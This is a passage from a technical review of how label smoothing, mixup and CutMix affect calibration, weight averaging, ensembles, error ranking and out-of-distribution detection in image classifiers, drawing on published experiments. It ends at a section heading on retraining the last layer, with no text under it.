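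The ImageNet fine-tuning recipe in *BEiT* (2021) uses label smoothing of 0.1, along with mixup and CutMix. *BEiT v2* (2022), which describes the model's successor, lists strengths of 0.8 for mixup and 1.0 for CutMix. The BEiT model that Hekler and colleagues tested was also fine-tuned on ImageNet-22K, so its settings may have differed.

It is less clear what EVA's fine-tuning used. *MIM-Refiner* (2024) uses the fine-tuning recipe from MAE, an earlier model pretrained on masked images, for other models of this kind. That recipe includes all three methods, so EVA plausibly used soft labels too, but this doesn't confirm it.

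| Model | Training stage | Mixup | CutMix | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Pretraining on ImageNet-22K | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| ConvNeXt | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | None | None | 0.1 |
| BEiT v2 | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Masked-image models, MAE recipe | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The full combination makes labels very soft. With mixup at α = 0.8, the image with the larger share makes up about 0.77 of the blend on average. Adding label smoothing of 0.1 lowers the target for that image's class to about 0.69, compared with 0.90 with label smoothing alone.

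Recipes like these are still used. *ITNet* (2026) trains a new kind of network on ImageNet with the same three values and describes its setup as standard practice. But engineers don't always keep mixup when they fine-tune a strong pretrained model. *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner* (2022) reports that CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet without mixup and CutMix, possibly because blended images are unlike those in its pretraining. The paper kept label smoothing at 0.1, as the ConvNeXt recipe does.

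Some older designs have also been trained with soft labels. *AutoMix* (2021) trains small versions of Swin and ConvNeXt with the same settings, which switch randomly between mixup and CutMix. If the Swin model in Hekler and colleagues' study was trained similarly, soft labels were not enough to make it behave like the newer models. It is harder to tell whether the ResNet-50 was trained with soft labels, because Hekler and colleagues identify it only as a version trained on ImageNet, and training recipes for that network vary widely. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, a newer recipe alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%.

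### How much credit soft labels deserve

Label smoothing could account for nearly all of ConvNeXt's underconfidence on ordinary images. If the model had been trained with hard labels and were perfectly calibrated, its average confidence would be 86.2%. Smoothing of 0.1 multiplies the confidence that minimizes the loss by about 0.9, which would lower the average to 77.6%. The model would then be underconfident by 8.6 points, close to the measured ECE of 9.4 points.

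The match is striking, but it depends on the untested assumption that hard labels would have left ConvNeXt calibrated. Fine-tuned CLIP was clearly overconfident with hard labels, and label smoothing mostly offset that overconfidence instead of creating a large margin. ConvNeXt's pretraining already used soft labels, which may have left less overconfidence to offset.

Comparisons that change only the labels, such as the ImageNet experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues, are better evidence. Those experiments support the direction of the effect, but they used older convolutional networks without pretraining, so the effect in ConvNeXt or EVA could be much larger or smaller.

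The network's design can't explain the underconfidence by itself, since two models with the same design can evidently have quite different calibration. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models, including one with a ConvNeXt image network, were overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. It also found that, of two models trained on labelled images, the ConvNeXt was better calibrated on ImageNet than the ViT, the reverse of Hekler and colleagues' ranking.

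All three newer models were pretrained on ImageNet-22K, but so was the older ViT, which was overconfident. Pretraining data alone therefore doesn't explain the difference either. The newer models may still have benefited from how they were trained on those images, or from combining pretraining with soft labels.

Hekler and colleagues list network design, the scale and diversity of pretraining, and training methods such as augmentation and regularisation as possible causes, without singling out soft labels. They say that separating these causes would require large-scale training experiments. Based on their medical results, they put more weight on training than on design, particularly on extensive pretraining with images similar to the test images.

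The evidence that soft labels cause the underconfidence on ordinary images is stronger than the evidence that they explain the good calibration under severe shift. The newer models kept an advantage after correction, and soft labels affect accuracy much less than pretraining does.

### Four medical datasets

The pattern disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT for medical tasks. Like Kumar and colleagues, they trained the new final layer first and then the whole network, with smaller steps for the early layers. They chose the training settings for accuracy.

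| Dataset | Task | Images | Classes | Effect of correction on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | Benign or malignant | 780 | 2 | Smaller than on ImageNet |
| Chest X-rays of children | Pneumonia or not | 5,586 | 2 | Smaller than on ImageNet |
| Skin photographs | Type of lesion | 10,015 | 7 | Similar to ImageNet |
| Retinal scans | Type of disease | 109,309 | 4 | Smaller than on ImageNet |

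On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. The age of the design mattered less than whether it was convolutional. Hekler and colleagues think convolutional networks are better suited to the small local patterns in medical images, but they did not test this explanation. They plot the ECE values without listing them, so it is hard to judge how much better calibrated the convolutional networks were.

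They then damaged the skin photographs in 15 ways at five strengths. Some of the changes imitate problems in real clinical images, such as black corners or printed characters. ECE now rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT lost the least accuracy and had the smallest rise in ECE, but ConvNeXt was still the most accurate and had the lowest ECE under shift.

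The same designs had become better calibrated on corrupted ImageNet photographs, which is why Hekler and colleagues attribute that result to training. But fine-tuning on skin photographs changed several things at once. The new images looked less like the pretraining data, there were far fewer of them, and the training description mentions neither mixup nor label smoothing. If the last stage used hard labels, it could have removed the underconfidence that soft labels had created earlier. Repeating the skin experiment with label smoothing would help separate these explanations.

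The best correction also depended on the dataset. Two flexible methods that can reshape the whole relation between confidence and accuracy did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the medical datasets. Flexible methods need more held-out images, and a dataset of 780 ultrasound scans can't provide many.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) reused predictions from these medical models in a larger comparison of corrections. They scored each method by how often it beat the others on the Brier score, which also penalises corrections that make predictions less informative. In both groups of smaller image tasks, which include the four medical datasets, leaving the model uncorrected beat fewer than 20% of the alternatives on average. Correction is therefore usually worthwhile on ordinary medical test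 images, even where the gain is small. The comparison did not include shifted images.

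## Averaging a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version

A fine-tuned model's confidence can affect accuracy when engineers average the model with its pretrained version. Averaging recovers much of the accuracy that fine-tuning loses on shifted images, but an overconfident fine-tuned model can have too much influence on the result. Fine-tuning with soft labels makes the averaged model more accurate but can leave it badly underconfident.

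### How weight averaging works

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced the method, which they call WiSE-FT. They fine-tune CLIP in the standard way and then average each parameter with its pretrained value:

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \beta\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With a mixing weight $\beta$ of 0.5, a parameter that fine-tuning moved from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes 0.5. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the originals.

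A fine-tuned CLIP starts from the pretrained model's parameters, and accuracy stays high all the way along the line between the two sets of parameters. This is surprising because the average of two networks trained from different random parameters is usually no better than guessing. The table shows results for a large CLIP model, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, mean of five shifted sets |
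|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, last layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average, last layer only, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Average, all layers, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Average, all layers, best single $\beta$ for the column | 87.1 | 77.4 |

Averaging all the layers gave higher accuracy than either original model, both on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues recommend a mixing weight of 0.5 when nothing is known about the test images.

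Some of the improvement comes from images that both models get wrong but their average gets right. Lin and colleagues found a substantial number of these in every shifted set. They give the example of a dog with brown fur standing on grass. One model relies on the background and gives dog, cow and camel the logits 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The other relies on the fur and gives them 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models misclassify the dog, but their average logits are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives the correct class. The models agree about the animal's shape, but their errors favor different classes, so averaging reduces them.

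### Why an overconfident partner dominates

The errors cancel only if the two models have similar influence. Lin and colleagues show this with two versions of the five-feature model described earlier. Each version uses two stable and three spurious features, and the two versions share no features.

Suppose the pretrained model gives a shifted image the logits (5, 0, 0), with the correct class first. The fine-tuned model gives it (2, 3, 0), because all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class. The average is (3.5, 1.5, 0), which predicts the correct class. If the fine-tuned model's logits were six times as large, at (12, 18, 0), the average would be (8.5, 9, 0), which predicts the wrong class. Scaling the logits doesn't change the class the fine-tuned model predicts, but it makes that model's error outweigh the pretrained model's confident, correct prediction.

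Once one model's logits are more than five times too large, its top class becomes the combined prediction for every image where that class has a clear lead. The other model only breaks ties. For the severe shift used earlier, with $p = 0.9$, the accuracies are as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | 86.5% |
| Average, equal scales | 97.3% |
| Average, one model's logits more than 5 times as large | 93.5% |

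Lin and colleagues prove that unequal scales lower the average's accuracy by more than $34p^3/729$, which is 3.4 percentage points here. Even the unbalanced average is 7 points better than either model alone, so in this theoretical setting overconfidence reduces the benefit of averaging but does not remove it.

The result assumes unlimited training data and two equally accurate models with no features in common. A fine-tuned CLIP model must share many features with the pretrained one, and the two can differ a lot in accuracy on shifted images.

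The fine-tuned model also isn't always the more confident of the two. Wortsman and colleagues compared the gap between the top two logits in zero-shot CLIP and in a version with only its last layer fine-tuned. The gap was larger in the fine-tuned version on ImageNet, but larger in the zero-shot model under distribution shift. When the two models disagreed about an image, the averaged model's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2. The problem that Lin and colleagues describe therefore seems to come from fine-tuning the whole network.

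### BANG: soft labels before averaging

Temperature scaling can't solve this problem directly, because it changes a model's outputs, while WiSE-FT averages parameters. Lin and colleagues instead fine-tune CLIP with label smoothing, mixup or both, and then average the fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. They call this BANG, short for "balanced averaging". The table gives the percentage accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 with a mixing weight of 0.5.

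| Fine-tuning method | Fine-tuned model alone, shifted | Average, shifted | Average, ImageNet-A | Average, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (WiSE-FT) | 53.8 | 63.0 | 52.2 | 81.7 |
| Hard labels, changed colours | 54.2 | 63.4 | 53.2 | 81.7 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 82.1 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 | 57.9 | 81.5 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6 | 64.9 | 58.2 | 81.6 |

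The full method raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 1.9 points and hardly changed it on ImageNet. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, where the standard fine-tuned model had been badly overconfident.

### Is better calibration the reason?

Soft labels also change what the fine-tuned model learns, so the averaged model might improve only because the fine-tuned model is more accurate. This could explain all of mixup's benefit to the averaged model, since mixup raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 3.0 points and the averaged model's by only 1.7.

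That explanation fits label smoothing less well. At strengths of 0.05 and 0.20, label smoothing made the fine-tuned model slightly less accurate on shifted images than hard labels did (53.6% and 53.7%), but made the average more accurate (63.6% and 63.4%). Changing the colours of the training images, which doesn't reduce overconfidence, raised accuracy by 0.4 points both before and after averaging, while label smoothing at its best strength raised it by 0.5 before and 0.9 after. These results fit the idea that lower confidence helps, but the differences are only a few tenths of a point and the tables have no error bars.

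Lin and colleagues tried to isolate calibration by reducing the fine-tuned model's influence without retraining it. In one experiment, they changed the mixing weight only in the last layer and kept it at 0.5 elsewhere. Accuracy on the shifted sets stayed at 63.0%. They conclude that the imbalance affects the earlier layers too. But fine-tuning may have barely changed the last layer, in which case its mixing weight would hardly matter.

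In a second experiment, they changed the mixing weight for the whole network, and accuracy rose by 1.1 points to 64.1%, compared with BANG's gain of 1.9 points. They take this as evidence that WiSE-FT benefits from better calibration.

That inference is weak because they chose the weight separately for each shifted set, from 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, by its accuracy on that set. One of the four options was 0.5, which is ordinary WiSE-FT, so the experiment could only match the original result or improve on it. In the larger model tested by Wortsman and colleagues, choosing the best weight separately for each set raises the shifted average by about 0.7 points. (The last-layer experiment used the same selection and gained nothing, so selection doesn't guarantee an improvement.)

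A lower weight could also help for a simpler reason. It moves the whole network towards the pretrained model, which was much more accurate than the fine-tuned one on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. This could improve the averaged model even if both original models were perfectly calibrated. The experiment shows that 0.5 was not the best weight for every shifted set, but it does not show whether overconfidence was the cause. Choosing the weight without the shifted images would have removed the selection problem but left the cause uncertain.

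The last test uses images that the pretrained model classified correctly and the fine-tuned model got wrong. WiSE-FT corrected the fine-tuned model's mistake on 10.6% of all shifted images, and BANG on 13.4%. Lin and colleagues also compared the two models' margins on these images. A margin is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any wrong class. On average, the fine-tuned model's negative margin was larger in magnitude than the pretrained model's positive margin when fine-tuning used hard labels, but smaller when it used soft labels.

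This is what one would expect if the overconfident model's prediction had prevailed too often when the two models disagreed. The increase of 2.8 points is larger than the overall gain of 1.9, so BANG must have done slightly worse on the remaining images. But mixup and label smoothing changed the fine-tuned model's features as well as its confidence, so this test can't fully separate their effects either.

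### What averaging does to calibration

Lin and colleagues designed BANG to improve accuracy and don't report how well calibrated the averaged models are. Oh and colleagues measured calibration for WiSE-FT in the first version of their paper, using a mixing weight of 0.5. The table compares ECE before and after averaging.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet, fine-tuned | ImageNet, averaged | Shifted, fine-tuned | Shifted, averaged |
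|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.088 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.176 |
| Label smoothing | 0.046 | 0.523 | 0.115 | 0.360 |

Averaging raised accuracy under shift but made calibration on ImageNet much worse. It improved calibration on the shifted sets when the model was fine-tuned with hard labels, but made calibration much worse on every set when the model was fine-tuned with label smoothing. Averaging the label-smoothed model with its pretrained version is essentially the label-smoothing version of BANG.

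On ImageNet, at least 0.33 of the label-smoothed average's ECE of 0.523 must come from underconfidence, because overconfidence can't contribute more than the error rate, which was 19.3%. If the whole ECE came from underconfidence, the model's average confidence was only about 28%, though it was right 81% of the time.

With hard labels, the averaged model got 19.6% of ImageNet images wrong and had an ECE of 0.213. Because the ECE is slightly larger than the error rate, at least a little of it must come from underconfidence. The rest could come from overconfidence only if the model was almost certain of nearly all its wrong answers and less certain of many right ones. The model was much more likely underconfident overall, with an average confidence of about 59%.

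It is less certain whether the averaged models were overconfident or underconfident on the shifted images. A model with a confidence of 28% on ImageNet is unlikely to be more confident on harder images, so the label-smoothed average was almost certainly underconfident there too. The hard-label average's ECE of 0.176 could reflect either overconfidence or underconfidence, although underconfidence seems more likely.

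The five-feature model suggests why averaging lowers confidence. Each network adds up its features, then compares the sum with a template for each class. If only one of the two networks uses a feature, averaging halves that feature's weight in both steps, so it counts a quarter as much. The averaged network has ten features instead of five, so on a training image its logit for the correct class is 10/4 = 2.5, compared with 5 for either network alone. Confidence falls from 98.7% to 85.9%, even though every prediction is right.

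Averaging the two networks' logits instead would leave the correct logit at 5. Features that both networks use also keep their full weight, so the effect should be smaller in CLIP.

By the same calculation, a partner model with logits six times as large would raise the averaged network's correct logit to 8.75 and its confidence to over 99.9%. An overconfident partner can therefore make the average less accurate while keeping its confidence high. Label smoothing removes that extra confidence, which may be why the average with the label-smoothed model was so underconfident.

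### Choosing the mixing weight

The damage to calibration is avoidable. In the published version of their paper, Oh and colleagues chose the mixing weight for each fine-tuning method by ECE on ImageNet. The table shows each result before and after averaging.

| Method | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.5% → 62.4% | 0.088 → 0.071 | 0.219 → 0.121 |
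| LP-FT | 59.9% → 61.6% | 0.051 → 0.051 | 0.147 → 0.140 |
| FLYP | 59.4% → 63.4% | 0.064 → 0.077 | 0.184 → 0.153 |
| CaRot | 62.6% → 63.8% | 0.047 → 0.043 | 0.079 → 0.079 |

For standard fine-tuning, averaging now improved calibration on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and raised accuracy on the shifted sets by almost 5 points. On ImageNet-A, ECE fell from 0.300 to 0.151. Calibration probably improved because averaging with the pretrained model lowers confidence. The fine-tuned model is overconfident and the equal average is underconfident, so a model somewhere between them should have roughly the right confidence.

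FLYP's ECE on ImageNet rose even though the researchers chose the mixing weight to minimise it. A weight of 1 would have left the model unchanged, with an ECE of 0.064, so they evidently did not consider that weight.

CaRot gained the least accuracy of the four, and its ECE under distribution shift did not change. It already uses a slowly changing copy of CLIP as a teacher during training, which may provide much of the same benefit as averaging.

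The best mixing weight for accuracy also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on partly masked images and finds that a middle weight such as 0.5 is no longer close to the best. The paper suggests that this training may move the parameters out of the region where averaging with the pretrained model works well. An engineer who changes the fine-tuning method, for example by adding soft labels, therefore can't assume that 0.5 is still suitable.

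### Ensembles of networks trained with mixup

Soft labels cause a similar problem in ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks instead of their parameters. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members. Suppose one network gives dog and cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Their confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 average 0.75, but the ensemble predicts dog with a confidence of 0.65. Since ensembles are also usually more accurate than their members, combining well-calibrated networks tends to produce an underconfident ensemble.

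*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* tests this with mixup at α = 1 on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows results, all in percent, for BatchEnsemble, in which four networks share most of their parameters. The class-by-class version is explained below.

| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
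| CIFAR-10 | No mixup | 96.2 | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 97.0 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-by-class mixup | 96.9 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | No mixup | 81.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 83.1 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Class-by-class mixup | 83.0 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

On ordinary images, mixup raised accuracy but more than tripled ECE. Plots of accuracy against confidence show that the ensemble was underconfident, and more so than a single network trained with mixup. Label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially at strengths of 0.2 and above.

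On corrupted images, where networks tend to be overconfident, the lower confidence improved calibration. The mixup ensembles were still not well calibrated, with an ECE of about 9%, but without mixup the ECE was 13% or 19%.

A comparison with AugMix supports the idea that soft labels made the ensembles underconfident. AugMix combines several randomly altered versions of an image but keeps the image's hard label, and it did not cause underconfidence. Adding mixup to AugMix raised ECE from 1.0% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.0% to 4.2% on CIFAR-100.

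The paper's remedy is to use mixup only for classes on which the model is overconfident. After each epoch, the method compares each class's average confidence with its accuracy on held-out images. In the next epoch, it applies mixup to a class only if confidence was at least as high as accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the method used mixup in more than 80% of epochs for cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, but in fewer than 10% for cars and ships. The ensemble kept nearly all of mixup's gain in accuracy and was better calibrated on ordinary images than an ensemble trained without mixup. On corrupted images, it did about as well as one trained with ordinary mixup.

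The class-by-class version of mixup was less successful for four networks trained separately. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, their ECE was 2.1% without mixup, 9.4% with standard mixup and 5.2% with the class-by-class version. The class-by-class version also treats every image in a class alike, however difficult it is. On ImageNet, standard mixup barely changed the ECE of a BatchEnsemble of ResNet-50 networks, which was 2.0% without mixup and 2.1% with it. The class-by-class version gave 1.5%.

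These experiments don't involve CLIP or averaged parameters, but they suggest a change to BANG. Lin and colleagues chose the smoothing strength for its effect on accuracy. If the averaged model's confidence also matters, an engineer should choose the smoothing strength and mixing weight together and measure calibration after averaging. This is because settings that suit the fine-tuned model can make the averaged model's confidence far too low.

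## Costs of soft labels: spurious features, ranking of errors and unfamiliar classes

Soft labels can do harm that average confidence and ECE don't reveal. They can make a classifier rely more on a spurious feature, make its confidence less useful for telling right predictions from wrong ones, and make images from unfamiliar classes harder to detect. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained from scratch on small datasets or ImageNet, so it is less clear how much of this harm occurs in fine-tuned CLIP.

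### Why soft labels can favour a spurious feature

In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) proved that label smoothing and mixup make a two-class linear classifier rely on whichever of two features varies less within each class, even if the other feature separates the classes better.

Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using two numbers, one for the background and one for the animal's shape. The background number is 1 for every cow, because all the cows stand on the same grass, and −1 for every camel. The shape number is 2 or 4 for cows and −2 or −4 for camels, depending on how clearly the photograph shows the animal. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the gap between the cow and camel logits.

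With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.95. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is 2.94 above the other. A weight of 2.94 on the background produces this gap on every training image, but no weight on the shape can, because the shape takes two values. The table shows the average loss for three choices of weights.

| Weight on background | Weight on shape | Gaps in favour of the correct class | Loss, hard labels | Loss, smoothed labels |
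|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0 | 2.94 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 0 | 2.94 | 5.89 and 11.78 | 0.001 | 0.443 |
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.03 and 4.06 | 0.070 | 0.222 |

The last row shows the lowest loss the classifier can reach with smoothed labels and the shape alone, and the background still gives a lower one. With hard labels, wider gaps lower the loss, and the shape gives wider gaps for the same weight. Gradient descent on hard labels eventually gives the shape twice the weight of the background. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also favours the shape because the shape needs less weight to produce the same gap.

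Now suppose a cow stands on sand, so its background value is −1. The classifier trained with hard labels still gets it right, because twice the shape value outweighs the background value. The label-smoothed classifier predicts "camel" with 95% confidence, so in this example label smoothing causes overconfidence, although it usually reduces it.

Mixup also favors the background over the shape. An even blend of a cow and a camel always has a background of 0, which matches the label of 0.5 for each class. But blending a clear cow (4) with an unclear camel (−2) gives a shape of 1, which indicates a cow even though the label is still 0.5 for each class.

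For deep networks, Chidambaram and Ge proved only a lower bound on the loss. For label smoothing, it is

$$L \ge L_{\min} + C \sum_{y} P(y)\,\text{Var}\big(p(x) \mid y\big)$$

where $L_{\min}$ is the lowest possible loss, $P(y)$ is the share of images in class $y$, $p(x)$ is the network's predicted probabilities and $C$ is a positive constant. To get a low loss, a network must give nearly the same output for all images of a class. That doesn't tell us which features it uses, since a deep network can turn a shape of 2 and a shape of 4 into the same output. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that the bound doesn't describe how training proceeds.

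### Tests with planted shortcuts

Chidambaram and Ge first trained linear classifiers on two classes from CIFAR-10 (aeroplanes and cars) and two from CIFAR-100 (apples and aquarium fish). In every training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged, so a classifier that relied on this pixel would fail.

The experiment covered 20 strengths each of label smoothing, mixup and weight decay, with five training runs per setting. Test error was high at every strength of label smoothing and mixup, but much lower at every nonzero strength of weight decay. The trained weights confirmed that the soft-label classifiers relied mainly on the altered pixel.

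The second test used handwritten digits on faintly coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own background colour in training, and the colours switched between digits at test time. A small network with one hidden layer showed the same pattern.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of soft labels. The ranges for label smoothing and mixup started at zero, which means hard labels without weight decay, and the error was apparently high there too. The experiments therefore show that weight decay helped and that soft labels couldn't replace it, but not how label smoothing and weight decay work together, although many training recipes use both. Chidambaram and Ge also name the small scale of their experiments as a limitation.

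### Do these results conflict with those on CLIP?

Mixup made fine-tuned CLIP more accurate on shifted images, so soft labels don't always increase reliance on spurious features. The theory predicts harm when a spurious feature is almost constant within each class. Backgrounds in ImageNet vary a lot, and an animal's shape may often be the steadier feature, in which case soft labels would favour shape. CLIP also starts with pretrained features, which may already have similar values for very different pictures of a cow.

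The two results therefore seem to apply to different kinds of data. The risk should be greatest when every training image of a class contains a nearly identical feature, such as a mark printed by one hospital's scanner. Chidambaram and Ge suggest checking the training data for such features if soft labels fail to make a model more robust.

Choosing which images to mix can also weaken a spurious link. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) describes LISA, a method that blends images of the same class with different spurious features, or images of different classes with the same spurious feature. A cow on grass blended with a cow on sand is still labelled "cow", so the background becomes less informative. LISA considerably improved accuracy on the groups of images where models did worst, but it needs labels for the spurious feature.

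### Good calibration with a worse ranking

Even a well-calibrated classifier's confidence may not show which of its predictions are wrong. Finding the errors requires wrong predictions to have lower confidence than right ones, whatever the exact probabilities.

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that mixup and label smoothing lowered ECE but left models underconfident on correct predictions and made right and wrong predictions harder to separate. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that popular calibration methods also made errors harder to detect on ImageNet.

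Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, offer an explanation based on the gradient. If $q$ is the true probability that a prediction is correct, label smoothing of strength $e$ changes the gradient on the predicted class's logit by

$$e\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

A positive change in the gradient pushes the logit down, so label smoothing holds back the top logit most when the prediction is likely to be right. For example, suppose a model classifies one ImageNet training image correctly and another incorrectly, both with a confidence of 0.9. With hard labels, the gradient on the top logit is −0.1 for the correct prediction, so training raises the logit. Label smoothing of 0.1 changes this gradient to −0.0001, which removes nearly all of the upward push. For the wrong prediction, the gradient changes only from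 0.9 to 0.8999, so training pushes that logit down no harder than before.

This doesn't necessarily worsen the ranking. If a model learned the smoothed probabilities exactly, its predictions would keep their order, because smoothing shrinks every top probability by the same rule. Xia and colleagues argue that the ranking gets worse because real models fit some images better than others. The argument also concerns training images, so experiments are needed to show whether it holds for new ones.

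### How many confident errors get through

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the strength of label smoothing. They accepted each model's most confident predictions and counted the errors among them. Label smoothing slightly reduced errors when they accepted every prediction, but increased them when they accepted only the most confident ones. To keep the error rate within 1%, they had to reject almost all of the label-smoothed models' predictions.

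The harm was greater under distribution shift. The researchers combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with the ImageNet-Sketch images and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions, 9,088 in total.

| Smoothing strength | ResNet-50, all accepted errors | ResNet-50, accepted sketches | ResNet-50, error rate on them | Transformer, all accepted errors | Transformer, accepted sketches | Transformer, error rate on them |
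|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard labels) | 168 | 1,148 | 6.4% | 125 | 559 | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 470 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 260 | 859 | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 774 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 357 | 1,161 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 905 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 548 | 1,470 | 20.0% |

At a strength of 0.1, the usual setting, label smoothing nearly tripled the ResNet-50's accepted errors and more than doubled the transformer's.

Xia and colleagues found the same effect in a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. The label-smoothed version mistook part of a pavement for road with very high confidence, while the version trained with hard labels made the same mistake with much lower confidence. This experiment is their closest to fine-tuning, because most of the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Label smoothing also worsened the ranking in small tests on text and, to a lesser extent, on tables of data.

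In earlier comparisons, several models trained with label smoothing seem to rank their errors poorly, including ConvNeXt, which Hekler and colleagues recommend for its calibration. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

### Restoring the ranking

Temperature scaling is unlikely to improve the ranking of errors, because corrections that raise or lower all confidences by the same rule rarely change their order (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

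Xia and colleagues recommend replacing confidence with a different score, which an earlier study had introduced:

$$s = \frac{\max_k\,(z_k - \bar{z})}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar{z}|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average logit, and $p$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen using held-out images. This method resembles that of Wei and colleagues but needs no retraining.

It works because label smoothing affects the size of the top logit. Among a label-smoothed model's predictions with the same confidence, the wrong ones tended to have larger top logits. Suppose one image's two largest logits are 8 and 6, and another's are 12 and 10. If the other classes are negligible, confidence is 88% in both cases. With $p = 5$, the scores are 0.958 and 0.935, so the second prediction, which is more likely to be wrong, now ranks lower.

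With the new score, label-smoothed models ranked their errors almost as well as models trained with hard labels, whose own ranking changed little. Some errors still scored high, including a large group of wrongly labelled pixels in one street scene. The score also isn't a probability, so an engineer would use softmax confidence to estimate the chance of an error and the new score to choose which cases to check.

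### Images from unfamiliar classes

Soft labels can make images from unfamiliar classes harder to detect, even if they lower the model's confidence on those images. Detection requires a difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, and soft labels can shrink it.

Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared two versions of ResNet-50 from torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models. The newer version classifies more ImageNet test images correctly (80.9%, compared with 76.2%) but is worse at detecting images from unfamiliar classes. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC fell from 83.0% to 72.8% with the largest logit as the score, and from about 81% to 77% with ordinary confidence.

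To find the cause, they trained a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes and added the newer techniques separately. The table combines results for unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes with results for those that don't. The last column uses a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of similar training images.

| Added technique | Accuracy | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, feature distance |
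|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 86.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Mixup, α = 0.2 | 87.1% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| CutMix, α = 1 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.9% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing | 86.9% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Random erasing of image areas | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| Full newer recipe | 88.1% | 82.0% | 86.6% |

The paper blames label smoothing and "mixup", but there "mixup" means mixup and CutMix together. The supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* separates them, and mixup at α = 0.2 cost only half a point. Stronger mixup did more harm, lowering AUROC to 84.7% at α = 1 and 81.8% at α = 10. (Two tables list the label-smoothing result under mixup, so the exact difference between label smoothing and the mixup–CutMix combination is uncertain.)

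Soft labels can make unfamiliar classes harder to detect for a reason similar to the one behind the worse ranking of errors. Label smoothing and mixup lowered the largest logit by a greater proportion on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Suppose a familiar image has a top logit of 20 and an unfamiliar one has 15. If soft labels lower the first by 40% and the second by 15%, the logits become 12 and 12.75, and the unfamiliar image now looks more familiar than the familiar one.

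### Retraining only the last layer

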